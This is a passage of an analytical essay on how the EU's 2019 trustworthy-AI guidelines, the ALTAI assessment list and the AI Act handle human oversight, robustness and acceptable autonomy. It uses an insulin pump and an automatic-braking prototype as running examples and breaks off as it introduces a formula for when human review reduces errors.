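# Human oversight and technical robustness in the EU's trustworthy AI principles: how much autonomy is acceptable in high-stakes systems

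## What the EU guidelines require and what they leave open

Human oversight and technical robustness are two of the seven requirements in the European Union's voluntary ethics guidelines for trustworthy artificial intelligence (AI), published in April 2019. Human oversight means the arrangements by which people monitor an AI system, intervene in it, override it (replace, reverse or reject its output) or decide not to use it. Technical robustness means that the system behaves reliably as intended, including under faults, attacks and changed conditions. Both requirements bear on how much autonomy a system should have when an error can injure someone or deprive them of their liberty. Autonomy is the degree to which the system decides and acts without a person approving its actions or being able to correct them in time.

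The European Commission published its *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) on 8 April 2019. The guidelines are not legally binding, and they express the views of the independent High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, which wrote them, not those of the Commission. The Commission set up the group in June 2018. It had 52 members when it released a first draft that December, including philosophers, computer scientists, people from companies such as Airbus, Bosch and SAP, and representatives of consumer groups, trade unions and digital-rights organisations. The draft received more than 500 comments. The AI Act later introduced binding duties on oversight and robustness for the systems it classes as high-risk.

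The group defines trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust. It starts from four ethical principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability, which roughly means that people can understand how a system works and identify who is accountable for it. From these the group derives seven requirements. Two are human agency and oversight, and technical robustness and safety. The other five cover privacy and the handling of data, transparency, fair treatment of a diverse public, the good of society and the environment, and accountability. Oversight comes mainly from the principle of human autonomy, and robustness mainly from prevention of harm. Those two principles can conflict, since one way to protect people from harm is to take a decision away from them.

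An automated insulin pump illustrates both requirements. A person with type 1 diabetes wears a glucose sensor and a small pump. A control program reads the sensor, predicts the wearer's future glucose level and adjusts the insulin, typically every five minutes. Too much insulin can leave the wearer confused or unconscious, while too little causes harm over hours. The wearer is the person best placed to notice either problem, but is asleep for about a third of each day.

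### Three forms of oversight

The requirement on human agency and oversight has two parts. Agency means that people who use a system or live with its results should understand it well enough to make their own informed decisions. Someone wearing the pump, for example, should know that the program reacts to an unannounced meal only once glucose has begun to rise. Oversight means human control over the system, and the group names three ways to arrange it.

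Human-in-the-loop means that a person can intervene in every decision cycle of the system. On the pump, the wearer could approve or change each five-minute adjustment. Human-on-the-loop means that people can intervene during the system's design cycle and monitor its operation. Engineers intervene in the design when they fix the pump's maximum dose, and a clinic monitors the operation when it reviews the pump's records every month. Human-in-command, the broadest of the three, means that people can oversee the system's overall activity, including its economic, societal, legal and ethical impact, and decide when and how to use it in any particular situation. A doctor does this by judging that a patient should not have automatic dosing at all, and so does a wearer who switches it off before a long run. The group also includes in human-in-command the choice of how much discretion people keep and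 the ability to override a decision of the system.

A single pump can have all three kinds of oversight, so they don't form a scale from tight control to loose. Each is a capability, and a person can have the capability to intervene but lack the time, information or alertness to do it well. Human-on-the-loop is looser than the name suggests. Its definition places intervention in the design cycle and monitoring in operation, so on a strict reading the person who watches the machine need not be able to stop it, and only human-in-command includes the power to override.

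### Robustness and the fallback plan

Under the requirement on technical robustness and safety, developers should anticipate risks so that the system reliably behaves as intended, causes as little unintended harm as possible and causes no unacceptable harm. This should still hold when the operating environment changes or when other agents, human or artificial, work against the system.

The group divides the requirement into four parts. One, resilience to attack and security, would cover a stranger who sends the pump a false dosing command by radio. Another, accuracy, covers how closely the program's predictions match the wearer's actual glucose. Where some errors are unavoidable, the group wants the system to indicate how likely they are. A third, reliability and reproducibility, means working properly across a range of inputs and situations, and behaving the same way under the same conditions.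 A pump that works well on ordinary days but misjudges a fever is not reliable in this sense, even if its average performance is good.

The remaining part, general safety, includes the fallback plan, which is what the system does when it cannot continue normally. The guidelines give two examples: the system can switch from a statistical procedure to a rule-based one, or it can call for a human operator before continuing. If the pump's glucose sensor starts returning nonsense, a program with a rule-based fallback stops predicting and delivers a fixed background rate that the doctor entered weeks ago. A program with a human fallback suspends automatic dosing, sounds an alarm and waits for the wearer. Both designs fit the definition, but they could affect a sleeping wearer very differently.

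The group says that how much safety engineering a system needs depends on the size of the risk it poses. This is sensible, but the requirement gets little more specific than that.

### Where the two requirements meet

Several passages in the Commission's guidelines link human oversight to technical robustness, although the two look like separate jobs, one for managers and one for engineers. Those passages contain most of the expert group's guidance on autonomy.

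In its definition of human-in-the-loop, the group observes that intervention in every decision cycle is in many cases neither possible nor desirable. The pump illustrates both claims. One adjustment every five minutes comes to 288 a day, and the wearer can't approve the 96 that occur during eight hours of sleep. The wearer could approve the daytime ones, but the device is meant to spare people that work, and someone approving nearly 200 adjustments a day is unlikely to check them carefully. A developer can show that intervention is impossible from time and numbers alone, but calling it undesirable is a judgement that human involvement would have more drawbacks than benefits. A developer who relies on that judgement ought to have evidence from the use in question. The group doesn't ask for this evidence or indicate which cases it has in mind.

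Other things being equal, the less oversight a person can exercise over a system, the more extensive the testing and the stricter the governance it needs under the guidelines. The group does not specify how to measure any of these, or how much more testing and governance is needed as oversight falls. It also sets no minimum level of oversight below which no amount of testing and governance would be enough.

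The rule also assumes that testing can replace oversight, which is only partly true. Testing finds the failures that testers thought to look for, but an attentive person sometimes catches one that nobody anticipated. The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) warns that traditional testing is not enough for systems whose behaviour is not fully predictable, and says developers should keep testing and validating after deployment. But monitoring a system in operation is half of the definition of human-on-the-loop, so part of what compensates for missing oversight is more oversight, by other people and at a later time. In the pump example, the manufacturer's engineers read the logs on Thursday because the wearer was asleep on Wednesday. Their review can improve the next version of the program, but it comes too late to help the wearer on Wednesday.

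The fallback plan can depend on the same weak oversight it is meant to compensate for. Oversight of the pump is weak at night, so the compensation rule requires stronger engineering, which includes a fallback plan. That plan may be to call for a human operator, but the operator is the sleeping wearer, whose falling glucose may already have made it hard to respond to an alarm. The group noticed this problem and added footnote 39 to the words about the human operator, saying that developers should also consider scenarios in which human intervention would not immediately be possible. Such scenarios are normal for a great many high-stakes systems and should be addressed in the main text. Developers also only have to consider them, so a manufacturer could satisfy the footnote by thinking about the unconscious wearer, writing the thought down and still shipping the alarm-only design.

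The last clause, on trade-offs, is part of the accountability requirement and applies when the requirements conflict. The decision-maker should identify the interests and values at stake, acknowledge the conflict openly and evaluate it in terms of the risk to ethical principles, including fundamental rights. They must give reasons for the decision, document them, answer for the outcome and keep the decision under review. If no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, development, deployment and use of the system should not proceed in that form.

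That final condition is the nearest thing in the text to a limit on autonomy. Suppose the pump's designers are choosing the largest dose the program may deliver without the wearer's confirmation. A high maximum lets the program respond when the wearer has badly underestimated a dinner, but it also permits a dangerous overdose if the sensor wrongly reads high during the night. A low maximum guards against the faulty sensor, but it can leave a sleeping wearer with high glucose for hours because nobody is awake to confirm a larger dose. The designers could justify either choice. They would have to stop under this clause only if they themselves concluded that neither was acceptable, and even then the words "in that form" leave them free to change the design and try again.

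### What the text leaves undecided

The guidelines set no threshold for autonomy in safety-critical or any other uses. The group also declines to rank its requirements, calling them all equally important. That is reasonable for a general list, but it doesn't help someone who has to choose between a confirmation prompt, which serves oversight, and uninterrupted dosing, which serves safety better on most nights.

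The guidelines also leave open who chooses. The decision-maker is accountable, but the group doesn't identify who that is. For the pump, it could be the manufacturer that sets the dose ceiling, the hospital that buys the device, the doctor who adjusts it or the patient who wears it, and they want different things. In practice, the manufacturer will usually make the first choice because it is involved first, and it saves money if less testing turns out to be enough.

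The group had good reason not to set a single numerical limit on autonomy, because it was writing about AI in general. In its December draft, it pointed out that a system recommending songs does not raise the same sensitivities as one recommending a critical medical treatment, and it wanted a tailored approach for that reason. It also wrote that the guidelines were no substitute for regulation. However, the group could still have given sectors a procedure for setting their own limits. It could have specified what evidence to collect, such as error rates with and without a person involved or the time people need to respond, and who should sign off on the result.

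Luciano Floridi, an Oxford philosopher who sat in the group, wrote in *Establishing the rules for building trustworthy AI* that engineering systems with some autonomous agency requires a new ethical balance between human and artificial autonomy. The guidelines supply considerations for striking that balance but leave the decision to whoever builds or uses the system. The group presented its accompanying assessment list as an occasion for sustained ethical reflection and warned against treating it as a set of boxes to tick. Access Now, a digital-rights organisation that also had a representative in the group, replied in *Algorithmic accountability* that such reflection has its place only once an organisation has ticked every box for legal and human-rights compliance, and that the important thing was to know which boxes apply in all situations. Its concern was rights and not machine autonomy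 in particular, but the objection also applies to autonomy, because a developer can reflect at length on whether a pump should be able to act without a person and still not know whether that is allowed.

### The December draft and its levels of autonomy

In December 2018, four months before the final version, the High-Level Expert Group on AI's draft listed ten requirements, in alphabetical order to stress that they mattered equally. One of them, "Governance of AI Autonomy (Human oversight)", framed oversight as a way to govern the machine's autonomy. Robustness, safety and respect for human autonomy were three separate requirements. The April 2019 version reduced the ten requirements to seven, combined oversight with human agency and robustness with safety, and removed the machine's autonomy from the headings.

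The compensation rule changed along with the headings. The December draft called for more extensive testing and stricter governance when a system had more autonomy, whereas the April version called for them when there was less human oversight. The two rules often agree, but they can give different results in fairly ordinary cases. For example, a simple insulin pump can only suspend insulin when glucose runs low, while a full system can also raise the dose. Nobody oversees either device while the wearer is asleep, so the April rule on its own treats them alike. The December rule requires more of the full system because it does more by itself. The rules also differ when the same full system is used by a toddler instead of an attentive adult. Its autonomy, meaning what it may do unprompted, is unchanged, so only the April rule requires extra testing and governance, because the toddler cannot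 oversee the system.

The April wording seems better for safety because it depends on what a person can do about an error. But it no longer makes developers ask directly how much the system does on its own, as the December text did. That question now arises only through what a person can do, or through the general principle that riskier systems need more safety measures.

A footnote in the draft set out a scale of autonomy. At level 1, the system responds to a stimulus by following fixed program code. At level 2, it can learn and adapt, but only within a model of its subject that the developers supplied. At level 3, it compares that model with its sensor data, and its behaviour follows the data in pursuit of a mission. At level 4, it works from a model of the world as perceived through its sensors and can make its own plans to meet given goals, which the group called operational autonomy.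 At level 5, it must also understand the rules and conventions of some part of the world. The group assigned responsibility for behaviour to the developer at levels 1 and 2 and thought level 5 would need a legal framework and international conventions, but it attached no limit to any level.

Limits based on this scale would probably not have worked. The levels describe how sophisticated the machine's internal model is, which is a poor guide to danger. The insulin pump would be at level 2 or 3, while a robot vacuum cleaner that maps the living room and plans its own route could arguably be at level 4. The group also treated the level of autonomy as a result of the use case and of how sophisticated the system needs to be for the task, which makes it more an outcome of the design process than a quantity to be capped. The April text no longer includes the scale.

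Other parts of the draft were more practical. It called for more or earlier human intervention in systems with a greater impact on society, and said users, particularly at work, should be free to deviate from a system's recommendations or decisions. It warned that systems must keep behaving as intended when feedback signals become sparser, as they do when a pump's sensor drops in and out. Its fallback plan already had the same two options as the April version, rule-based operation and a human operator. It had no counterpart to footnote 39, so at some point between December and April the group recognised that the operator might not be there.

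The draft came close to setting a limit on autonomy in one area, lethal autonomous weapons. The group wrote that these weapons can operate without meaningful human control over selecting and attacking individual targets, and it backed the European Parliament's call for a common, legally binding position on them. But it left others to set the limit, and the passage is in a chapter on critical concerns that, according to the draft, had divided the members.

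The group also promised that the final version would contain assessment lists tailored to four uses: diagnosis and treatment in healthcare, autonomous driving, insurance premiums, and profiling and law enforcement. The guidelines published in April contained one general list instead. At least the healthcare and driving lists would have had to address how much a machine may do when no person can step in.

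### The assessment list

That general list went through a trial from June to December 2019, and the group released the final version, *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*, on 17 July 2020. According to the European Commission's ALTAI web page (2020), more than 350 stakeholders took part in the trial, and the group held fifty in-depth interviews with companies. ALTAI is a self-assessment questionnaire. Organisations may use the parts they find relevant and add others, and the group does not guarantee that a system assessed with it meets the seven requirements.

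In the part on human oversight, the developer first marks whether the system is self-learning or autonomous and whether a human in the loop, on the loop or in command oversees it, choosing all the options that apply. The developer then reports whether the overseers have had specific training, whether there is a way to detect and respond to adverse effects, whether there is a "stop button" or procedure to abort an operation safely when needed, and whether any oversight and control measures reflect the system's self-learning or autonomous nature. In the part on robustness, the developer reports whether there are tested, failsafe fallback plans for errors of any origin, with governance procedures to trigger them. Further questions cover fault tolerance, for instance through a duplicate system running in parallel, and a procedure for handling low-confidence results.

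These are good questions, and a pump company that answered them honestly would probably find something to fix, but the answers have no consequences. Suppose one company makes an insulin pump that reverts to a fixed background rate when its sensor fails, and has tested this on hundreds of simulated nights. Another makes a pump that sounds an alarm and waits, tested on a bench with an engineer standing next to it. Both can answer "yes" to the question about tested fallback plans. A third company could tick "autonomous", tick none of the forms of oversight, answer "no" on the stop button and still have completed the list. The list has no rule that makes this combination unacceptable for an insulin pump or acceptable for a spam filter.

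The accountability part of the list keeps the April procedure for trade-offs, in which developers are to weigh the risk to ethical principles and document their reasons. It adds that they should also weigh the risk to safety. But the paragraph on trade-offs omits the April condition that a system with no acceptable trade-off should not proceed in that form.

### A driver-assistance system put through the list

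Borg, Bronson and colleagues (2021) applied the list to a driver-assistance system in *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI in the Context of Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems*. The system, SMIRK, is a research prototype that automatically brakes a car for pedestrians. Radar detects objects ahead. If a collision is less than four seconds away, a camera image goes to a neural network trained to recognise pedestrians, and the car brakes if the network finds one. A separate monitor, called a safety cage, checks whether each image resembles the network's training data. If an image is too unusual, SMIRK disregards the network's output and requests a handover to the driver. Two of the authors drafted the answers to the list, two more revised them with a focus on ethics, and four from industry checked the result.

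The team classed SMIRK as human-on-the-loop because it brakes without any input or approval from the driver. They reported that no procedure exists for aborting one of its momentary decisions, which might seem a serious gap in a machine that can brake hard. They concluded that the developers need proper training in how to exercise oversight. This may well be right, but the team chose that remedy themselves, and the list has no entry for checking whether training engineers makes up for the lack of an abort procedure in the car.

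In their hazard analysis for SMIRK, Borg and colleagues judged the main hazard to be "ghost" braking, where the system brakes for a pedestrian who isn't there and the car behind may run into it. The driver can still brake if SMIRK misses a pedestrian, but has no means of cancelling ghost braking. Human oversight therefore doesn't cover the hazard that worried the team most, and preventing it depends on engineering, chiefly on the safety cage. The compensation rule applies here, but how good the cage has to be remains an open question. Borg and colleagues found every robustness question relevant to their system, and noted that the questions are very broad and leave the developing organisation to argue that its measures are sufficient.

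SMIRK's fallback also raises the problem in footnote 39. The system issues its handover request when a collision may be less than four seconds away. Because it counts as Level 2 on the car industry's scale of driving automation, the driver is supposed to watch the road throughout, so the request reaches someone who should already be in control. A developer's answers on a form cannot establish whether the driver is actually watching.

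Borg and colleagues also assessed four planned versions of the system. All four get the same oversight label, human-on-the-loop, but its meaning varies between them. The first two have no network connection, so the manufacturer's engineers cannot see what the system did on the road, and only the driver can monitor it. The third version sends its images, radar data and outputs back for analysis. The fourth does that and also retrains its neural network every night in each car. Engineers would then see far more of what the system does, but the network controlling the brakes would no longer be exactly the one they tested.

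This is a single, undemanding case. SMIRK existed in a simulator, the supplier company in the paper is fictional, and the assessors were people involved in the project. The case is therefore weak evidence on whether ALTAI makes systems safer, but better evidence on what the list is like to use. The paper is fairly positive about using it. Most of the list applied to SMIRK, though questions on matters such as emotional attachment make little sense for a braking system. The paper recommends cutting repetition, adding variants for different stages of a system's life, and referring explicitly to existing safety and security standards. It also calls for versions adapted to particular domains, which the expert group had promised for autonomous driving in December 2018.

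## How the AI Act turns the two requirements into law

Under the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, a system can be high-risk for two reasons. Some systems are regulated products, or safety components of such products, that an outside body must assess before sale. An insulin pump that doses automatically would normally qualify, provided that its control program counts as AI. Other systems are high-risk because of how they are used. Annex III of the Act lists these uses, which include remote face recognition, safety functions in electricity and water supply, recruitment, policing and asylum. Most duties fall on the provider, which develops the system or places it on the market. The deployer, which uses the system under its own authority, has fewer duties. None of these duties applies before December 2027.

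### Oversight under Article 14

*Article 14*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act as amended to 27 July 2026, sets out the oversight requirement. Paragraph 1 obliges the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Intervention during the design cycle, which counted as a form of oversight in 2019, is therefore not enough on its own. But "in use" is a loose phrase, because a pump model stays in use for years, and engineers who only review its logs afterwards are arguably overseeing it during that period.

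Under paragraph 2, human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both in intended use and in misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. This applies "in particular" to risks that persist after the provider has applied the Act's other requirements, including robustness. Oversight therefore supplements the technical measures, but the words "in particular" mean that it is not limited to the risks those measures leave.

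Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to be commensurate with "the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". This differs from the guidelines' compensation rule, which called for more testing and stricter governance when there was less oversight. Under the Act, a system that does more by itself generally needs more oversight, and extra testing alone won't satisfy the paragraph. But a more autonomous system can also be less risky. A pump that adjusts insulin all night is highly autonomous, yet its users may have fewer episodes of dangerously low blood sugar than patients who manage their own doses. Paragraph 3 lists both risk and autonomy but provides no method for weighing them.

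The provider can build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. A manufacturer that specified suitable measures before putting the pump on the market could therefore leave all the oversight to a hospital.

Paragraph 4 lists five abilities that the people who oversee the system must have. Suppose a hospital assigns the night nurse to oversee the automatic pumps on a ward. She must be able to understand what the pumps can and cannot do, and to monitor them well enough to notice anomalies. She must be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. She must be able to interpret the output correctly, for example by telling a measured glucose value from a predicted one. She must be able to decide, in any particular situation, not to use a pump, or to disregard, override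 or reverse its output. She must also be able to intervene in a pump's operation or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state.

Some of these abilities fit the pump better than others. The nurse can reject the next dose but cannot reverse insulin already in the patient's body. Knowing about automation bias won't necessarily protect her from it. The provider must enable the five abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", so it could argue that one of them doesn't suit its product.

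A safe state is a condition in which a system can remain without unacceptable risk. Stopping the machine does not always achieve this. A patient whose pump delivers no insulin will be in danger within hours, so the pump's safe state is more likely to be the fixed background rate that the doctor entered earlier. The stop provision is also weakly worded. It requires that the overseer be able to intervene *or* interrupt, so on a literal reading, a system that offers some other form of intervention needs no stop button.

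### Robustness under Article 15

The provider must also achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and maintain it throughout the system's life. The European Commission's *Article 15* gives no figure for an appropriate level. Providers must declare accuracy levels and the metrics behind them in the instructions for use, and the Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. A hospital could use the declarations to compare two pumps if both manufacturers chose the same metric.

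Providers must take technical and organisational measures to make systems "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, whether these arise inside the system or in its environment. The article does not require a particular method. Robustness "may" come from technical redundancy, which "may" include backup or fail-safe plans. The 2019 guidelines made the fallback plan part of the robustness requirement, whereas the Act treats it as one method among several.

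This makes some sense, since a duplicate sensor may protect a pump better than an elaborate plan for losing its only one. But it weakens the case against a pump that only sounds an alarm when its sensor fails. A regulator could not object simply because the pump has no rule-based fallback, and would have to argue that without one the pump is not as resilient as possible. That argument is good where the fallback is cheap and well understood, as a fixed background rate is, but the regulator has to make it case by case.

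The stop provision in Article 14 is firmer than anything in Article 15 on fallbacks. Subject to proportionality, the pump must reach a safe state when the nurse presses a button, but a plan for reaching one when the sensor has failed and nobody is watching is optional. The fallback plan seems to need the firmer requirement in a system whose overseer is often absent or asleep.

Article 15 also covers systems that keep learning after sale. Their developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs feed back into later operation. All high-risk systems must withstand attempts by outsiders to change their behaviour, for instance by corrupting the training data.

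### How Articles 9 and 26 connect them

Under the European Commission's *Article 9*, the provider decides how to combine oversight and robustness through risk management. It identifies the foreseeable risks, estimates them, adopts measures and repeats the process throughout the system's life. The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible, then add controls for those it cannot eliminate, and also supply information and, where appropriate, training. For the pump, this could mean capping the dose, adding an alarm for low glucose and teaching nurses how to respond. Much of human oversight belongs to the later steps, so a manufacturer should not use an alarm for a danger that a dose cap could remove.

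Paragraph 4 also requires the provider to consider how the requirements interact when applied together, and to aim for an appropriate balance. This is the Act's most direct treatment of conflict between oversight and robustness. It would apply, for example, to a confirmation prompt that gives the nurse control but delays an urgent correction. The provider has to consider the delay, but the article gives neither requirement priority.

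The residual risk must then be "judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. In effect, this is the Act's general limit on autonomy, but because it limits risk, a very autonomous system can pass if little can go wrong with it. Oversight and residual risk also depend on each other. Article 14 directs oversight at risks that persist after other measures, but the provider cannot determine the residual risk until it knows how well oversight works, so it will have to go through the analysis more than once.

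Testing makes the judgement less subjective. Before sale, the provider must test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds it set in advance, so it cannot look at the failure rate first and then call it acceptable. The tests must also show that the system meets every requirement in the same section of the Act, including Article 14 on human oversight. A manufacturer that relies on a nurse to catch wrong doses should therefore test whether nurses catch them.

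Paragraph 3 limits risk management to risks that the provider can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through design, development or technical information. Taken literally, this would exempt a risk that nobody can reduce from the acceptability test, which would be perverse. The problem is probably small in practice, because a provider can inform deployers about almost any risk it knows of.

Once the system is in use, Article 26 of the AI Act sets out the duties of the deployer, in this case the hospital. The hospital must follow the instructions for use, monitor the pumps, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it has reason to think that using the pumps as instructed may present a risk of the kind the Act defines, it must suspend their use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. It must also keep the logs under its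 control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. The hospital may still organise its own resources, and Article 26 sets no minimum number of nurses per pump.

A patient who wears the pump at home has no duties under Article 26, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. This is reasonable, since a patient cannot oversee the pump while asleep. But unless a clinic takes on the role of deployer, the manufacturer may have no deployer to whom it can assign night-time oversight, and would then have to make the pump safe by other means.

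### Whether robustness can replace oversight

Articles 14 and 15 are separate obligations, and doing exceptionally well on one does not exempt a provider from the other. *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), from the German electrical engineering association VDE, describes oversight as a mandatory risk control for every high-risk system. It also describes the duty as lasting throughout the system's lifecycle, whereas Article 14 covers only the period of use.

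A reading based on proportionality leaves more room to substitute technical robustness for human oversight. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* presents the Act's safeguards as proportional controls that become stricter as risks become more severe. A provider could then argue that excellent engineering has reduced its system's risk so much that occasional monitoring is enough.

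The wording partly supports that argument. Oversight is aimed particularly at risks that persist, so a provider that removes most of them leaves less for a person to do. However, the proportionality qualifications are in paragraphs 3 and 4, which concern the means of oversight. The duty in paragraph 1 to make effective oversight possible has no such qualification, so the better reading is that robustness can justify lighter oversight but some oversight is always required.

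Oversight also cannot replace robustness. Article 9 puts design before other controls, and Article 15 applies regardless of how many people oversee the system. Under the Commission's draft guidelines on classification, human involvement does not remove a system's high-risk status, so a manufacturer could not escape the robustness duty by having a doctor approve every dose.

### Whether a system is lawful if no one can correct it in time

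A program that disconnects part of an electricity grid within a tenth of a second of detecting a fault would probably be high-risk as a safety component in electricity supply. No operator can review the decision before it takes effect, but an operator can watch the program's performance, reconnect that part of the grid later and switch the program off if it keeps making mistakes.

On a strict reading of Article 14, this is not enough. Oversight must be effective and aim to prevent or minimise harm, and the overseer must be able to intervene. An operator who can act only after a hospital has lost power cannot prevent the outage. This reading fits the article's purpose, but it would also prohibit some protective systems that are useful because they act faster than people.

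The more permissive reading relies on the fact that the article sets no response time and no general duty to have a person approve an action. The legislators knew how to write such a duty, because paragraph 5 contains one for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. This rule has an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where the double check is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. If every high-risk system already needed a person who could step in before each action took effect, much of paragraph 5 would be unnecessary.

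The draft European standard on human oversight also appears to cover systems that people cannot correct in real time. The contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German edition of that draft, includes a clause on the "technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention" and lists retrospective review as a category of oversight measure, alongside continuous monitoring and intervention after an alert. A draft standard cannot settle what the Act means, but it is good evidence of how the specialists who will shape compliance understand the problem.

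The permissive reading is stronger. The grid program is probably lawful if operators can monitor it and take it out of service, and if the provider can show that the remaining risk is acceptable. A program that nobody could monitor or switch off would be much harder to reconcile with Article 14. The hard cases fall between these two, especially where a single error cannot be undone. Reviewing a fatal insulin dose the next morning may protect other patients, but it is hard to call that effective oversight of the treatment of the patient who died.

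### Who decides what is commensurate

The 2019 guidelines did not say who decides how much autonomy is acceptable. Under the Act, the provider decides first, because it identifies the oversight measures and carries out risk management before the system is sold. *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft standard from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC (prEN 18228), takes the same approach. It would require providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk that take into account both the probability and the severity of harm, but it does not specify acceptable levels of risk.

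The company that profits from selling the pump also sets the safety standard the pump has to meet, at least initially. One practical reason for this is that the manufacturer knows the design. But someone else needs to check both the criteria and the test results, and how much they check depends on why the system is classed as high-risk. An independent assessment organisation, known as a notified body, examines the pump's compliance before it is sold. The European Parliament and Council note that, among the Annex III uses, notified bodies currently assess only biometric systems, so a provider of the grid program would assess its own compliance.

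Public authorities can later disagree with the provider. National market surveillance authorities supervise most safety-critical systems. The Commission's AI Office supervises systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, with exceptions for regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice. If a provider contests an authority's view, the courts will eventually have to decide what "commensurate" means. Until then, the provider's own documentation will matter a lot.

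The deployer decides on staffing and training separately, and its choices may not match what the manufacturer assumed. A manufacturer may judge its pump acceptable assuming that a nurse responds within five minutes, while the hospital assigns one nurse to forty patients. The hospital would breach Article 26 if the instructions required a five-minute response and its staffing made that impossible, but it might not if they called only for "regular monitoring".

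### Products that sector law governs

Articles 14 and 15 do not apply directly to many of the systems for which autonomy matters most, including those in cars, aircraft, trains, ships' equipment and farm vehicles. The product laws in Section B of Annex I cover these products. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation that amended the Act in July 2026, keeps this arrangement. Only the classification rule, a new provision on real-world testing and the Act's closing articles apply to high-risk systems related to Section B products, along with a few rules on supervised trials in some cases. The automatic braking system that Borg and colleagues put through the assessment list would therefore not have to comply with Article 14, even as a commercial product.

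The two requirements can still affect these products indirectly, because the Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it adopts certain sector rules on AI safety components. For civil aviation, the amendment extended this duty to further parts of the aviation safety regulation, a change the European Parliament and Council described as a technical correction. The provisions adding the duty to the sector laws have applied since 27 July 2026, well before the high-risk requirements themselves. But taking a requirement into account is weaker than applying it. For example, the Commission could consider the stop procedure in Article 14 and reasonably conclude that an aircraft in flight needs something else.

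The main change in 2026 concerned machinery, such as factory robots and self-driving forklifts. The amendment moved it from Section A of Annex I, where the high-risk requirements apply directly, to Section B. The Commission must now add requirements to the separate Machinery Regulation so that the relevant parts of the AI Act, including those on oversight and robustness, are "reflected" there by 2 August 2028. The level of protection must be consistent with the Act. This gives the Commission less freedom than it has for aircraft, although EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, cautions in its *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

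Medical devices stay in Section A, so Articles 14 and 15 will apply directly to the insulin pump. But the amendment allows the Commission to limit specific duties for Section A products where sector law already provides equivalent or higher protection. The limits must not reduce the overall level of protection, and the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify them. A pump manufacturer therefore cannot yet be sure how much of Article 14 it must follow in addition to medical device law.

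The amendment also changed the definition of a safety component, which helps decide whether a product's software is high-risk. The European Parliament and Council wanted to exclude software that serves convenience, efficiency or automation but has no safety function. An app that reminds the wearer to order new sensors would fall outside the definition. The dosing program would still fall within it, even if the manufacturer markets it as a convenience, because a system counts if its failure would endanger health and safety.

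### The new dates and the unfinished standards

Under the original Act, the high-risk duties would have applied from 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for products in Annex I. The amendment, which entered into force six days before the first of those dates, moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council attributed the delay to late standards and guidance and to the slow establishment of national authorities. As of October 2026, no provider is legally required to comply with Article 14 or 15.

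Systems already on the market by those dates stay exempt unless their design later changes significantly. The European Parliament and Council explained that this applies to the type and model, not to each unit. A manufacturer that lawfully sells one pump of a given model in July 2028 could keep selling new units for years without meeting the requirements, as long as it doesn't change the design. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed. The exemption gives manufacturers a reason to keep an old design, even where an update would improve its fallback.

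The amendment also relaxed the Act's separate duty on AI literacy. Providers and deployers must now help their staff develop their knowledge of AI, but do not have to guarantee any particular level. The amendment left Article 26 unchanged, so a hospital that assigns oversight to a nurse must still choose one who is competent to do it.

Companies preparing for the new dates have only provisional guidance on oversight. AESIA, the Spanish AI supervisor, issued practical recommendations in its *Human oversight guideline* (2025), which it last revised on 10 December 2025 and planned to update once legislators had approved the amendment. The Commission also has to write guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26. The amendment sets a deadline of 1 August 2027 for guidelines on combining the Act with product law, but none for those on Articles 14 and 15.

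The most specific material so far is in the draft standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3. AESIA's guideline referred to an earlier plan for a single standard on logging, transparency and oversight. Oversight now has its own part, which is meant for organisations that supply AI systems in any sector. Its contents list includes clauses on the time available for a reaction, overloaded overseers, limits on the residual risk that deployers' measures may carry, and the transition to a safe state. It also includes a clause on testing for automation bias, whereas Article 14 only requires that overseers can remain aware of it. If the Commission accepts the finished standard and publishes its reference, providers that follow it will be presumed to comply with the parts of the Act it covers.

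DIN published the draft on 7 August 2026 and accepted comments until 7 October, so the wording may still change. The risk management draft, which CEN and CENELEC sent out for comment in May, is also unfinished. A pump manufacturer could use the two documents to learn how to document the time a nurse has to respond and how to compare the remaining risk with its own criteria, but it would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

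## When human review reduces errors and when it adds them

Human review can add errors as well as remove them, because a person who can override a system's mistakes can also override its correct outputs. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality notes that keeping a human in the loop relies on people being effective and consistent reviewers, which they aren't always. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) likewise warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that overseers can introduce their own inaccuracies and biases. Whether review improves accuracy depends on how often the system errs, how often reviewers miss those errors, and how often they override correct outputs.

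### The review inequality

Suppose a hospital changes its automatic insulin pumps so that a nurse checks every dose before the pump delivers it. Let p be the share of proposed doses that are wrong, d the share of those wrong doses that the nurse corrects, and f the share of correct doses that she spoils by changing them. After her review, the error rate is:

p(1 − d) + (1 − p)f

The first term is the wrong doses she misses and the second is the correct doses she spoils. Without her, the error rate would simply be p. Her review therefore improves accuracy only if:

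p·d > (1 − p)·f

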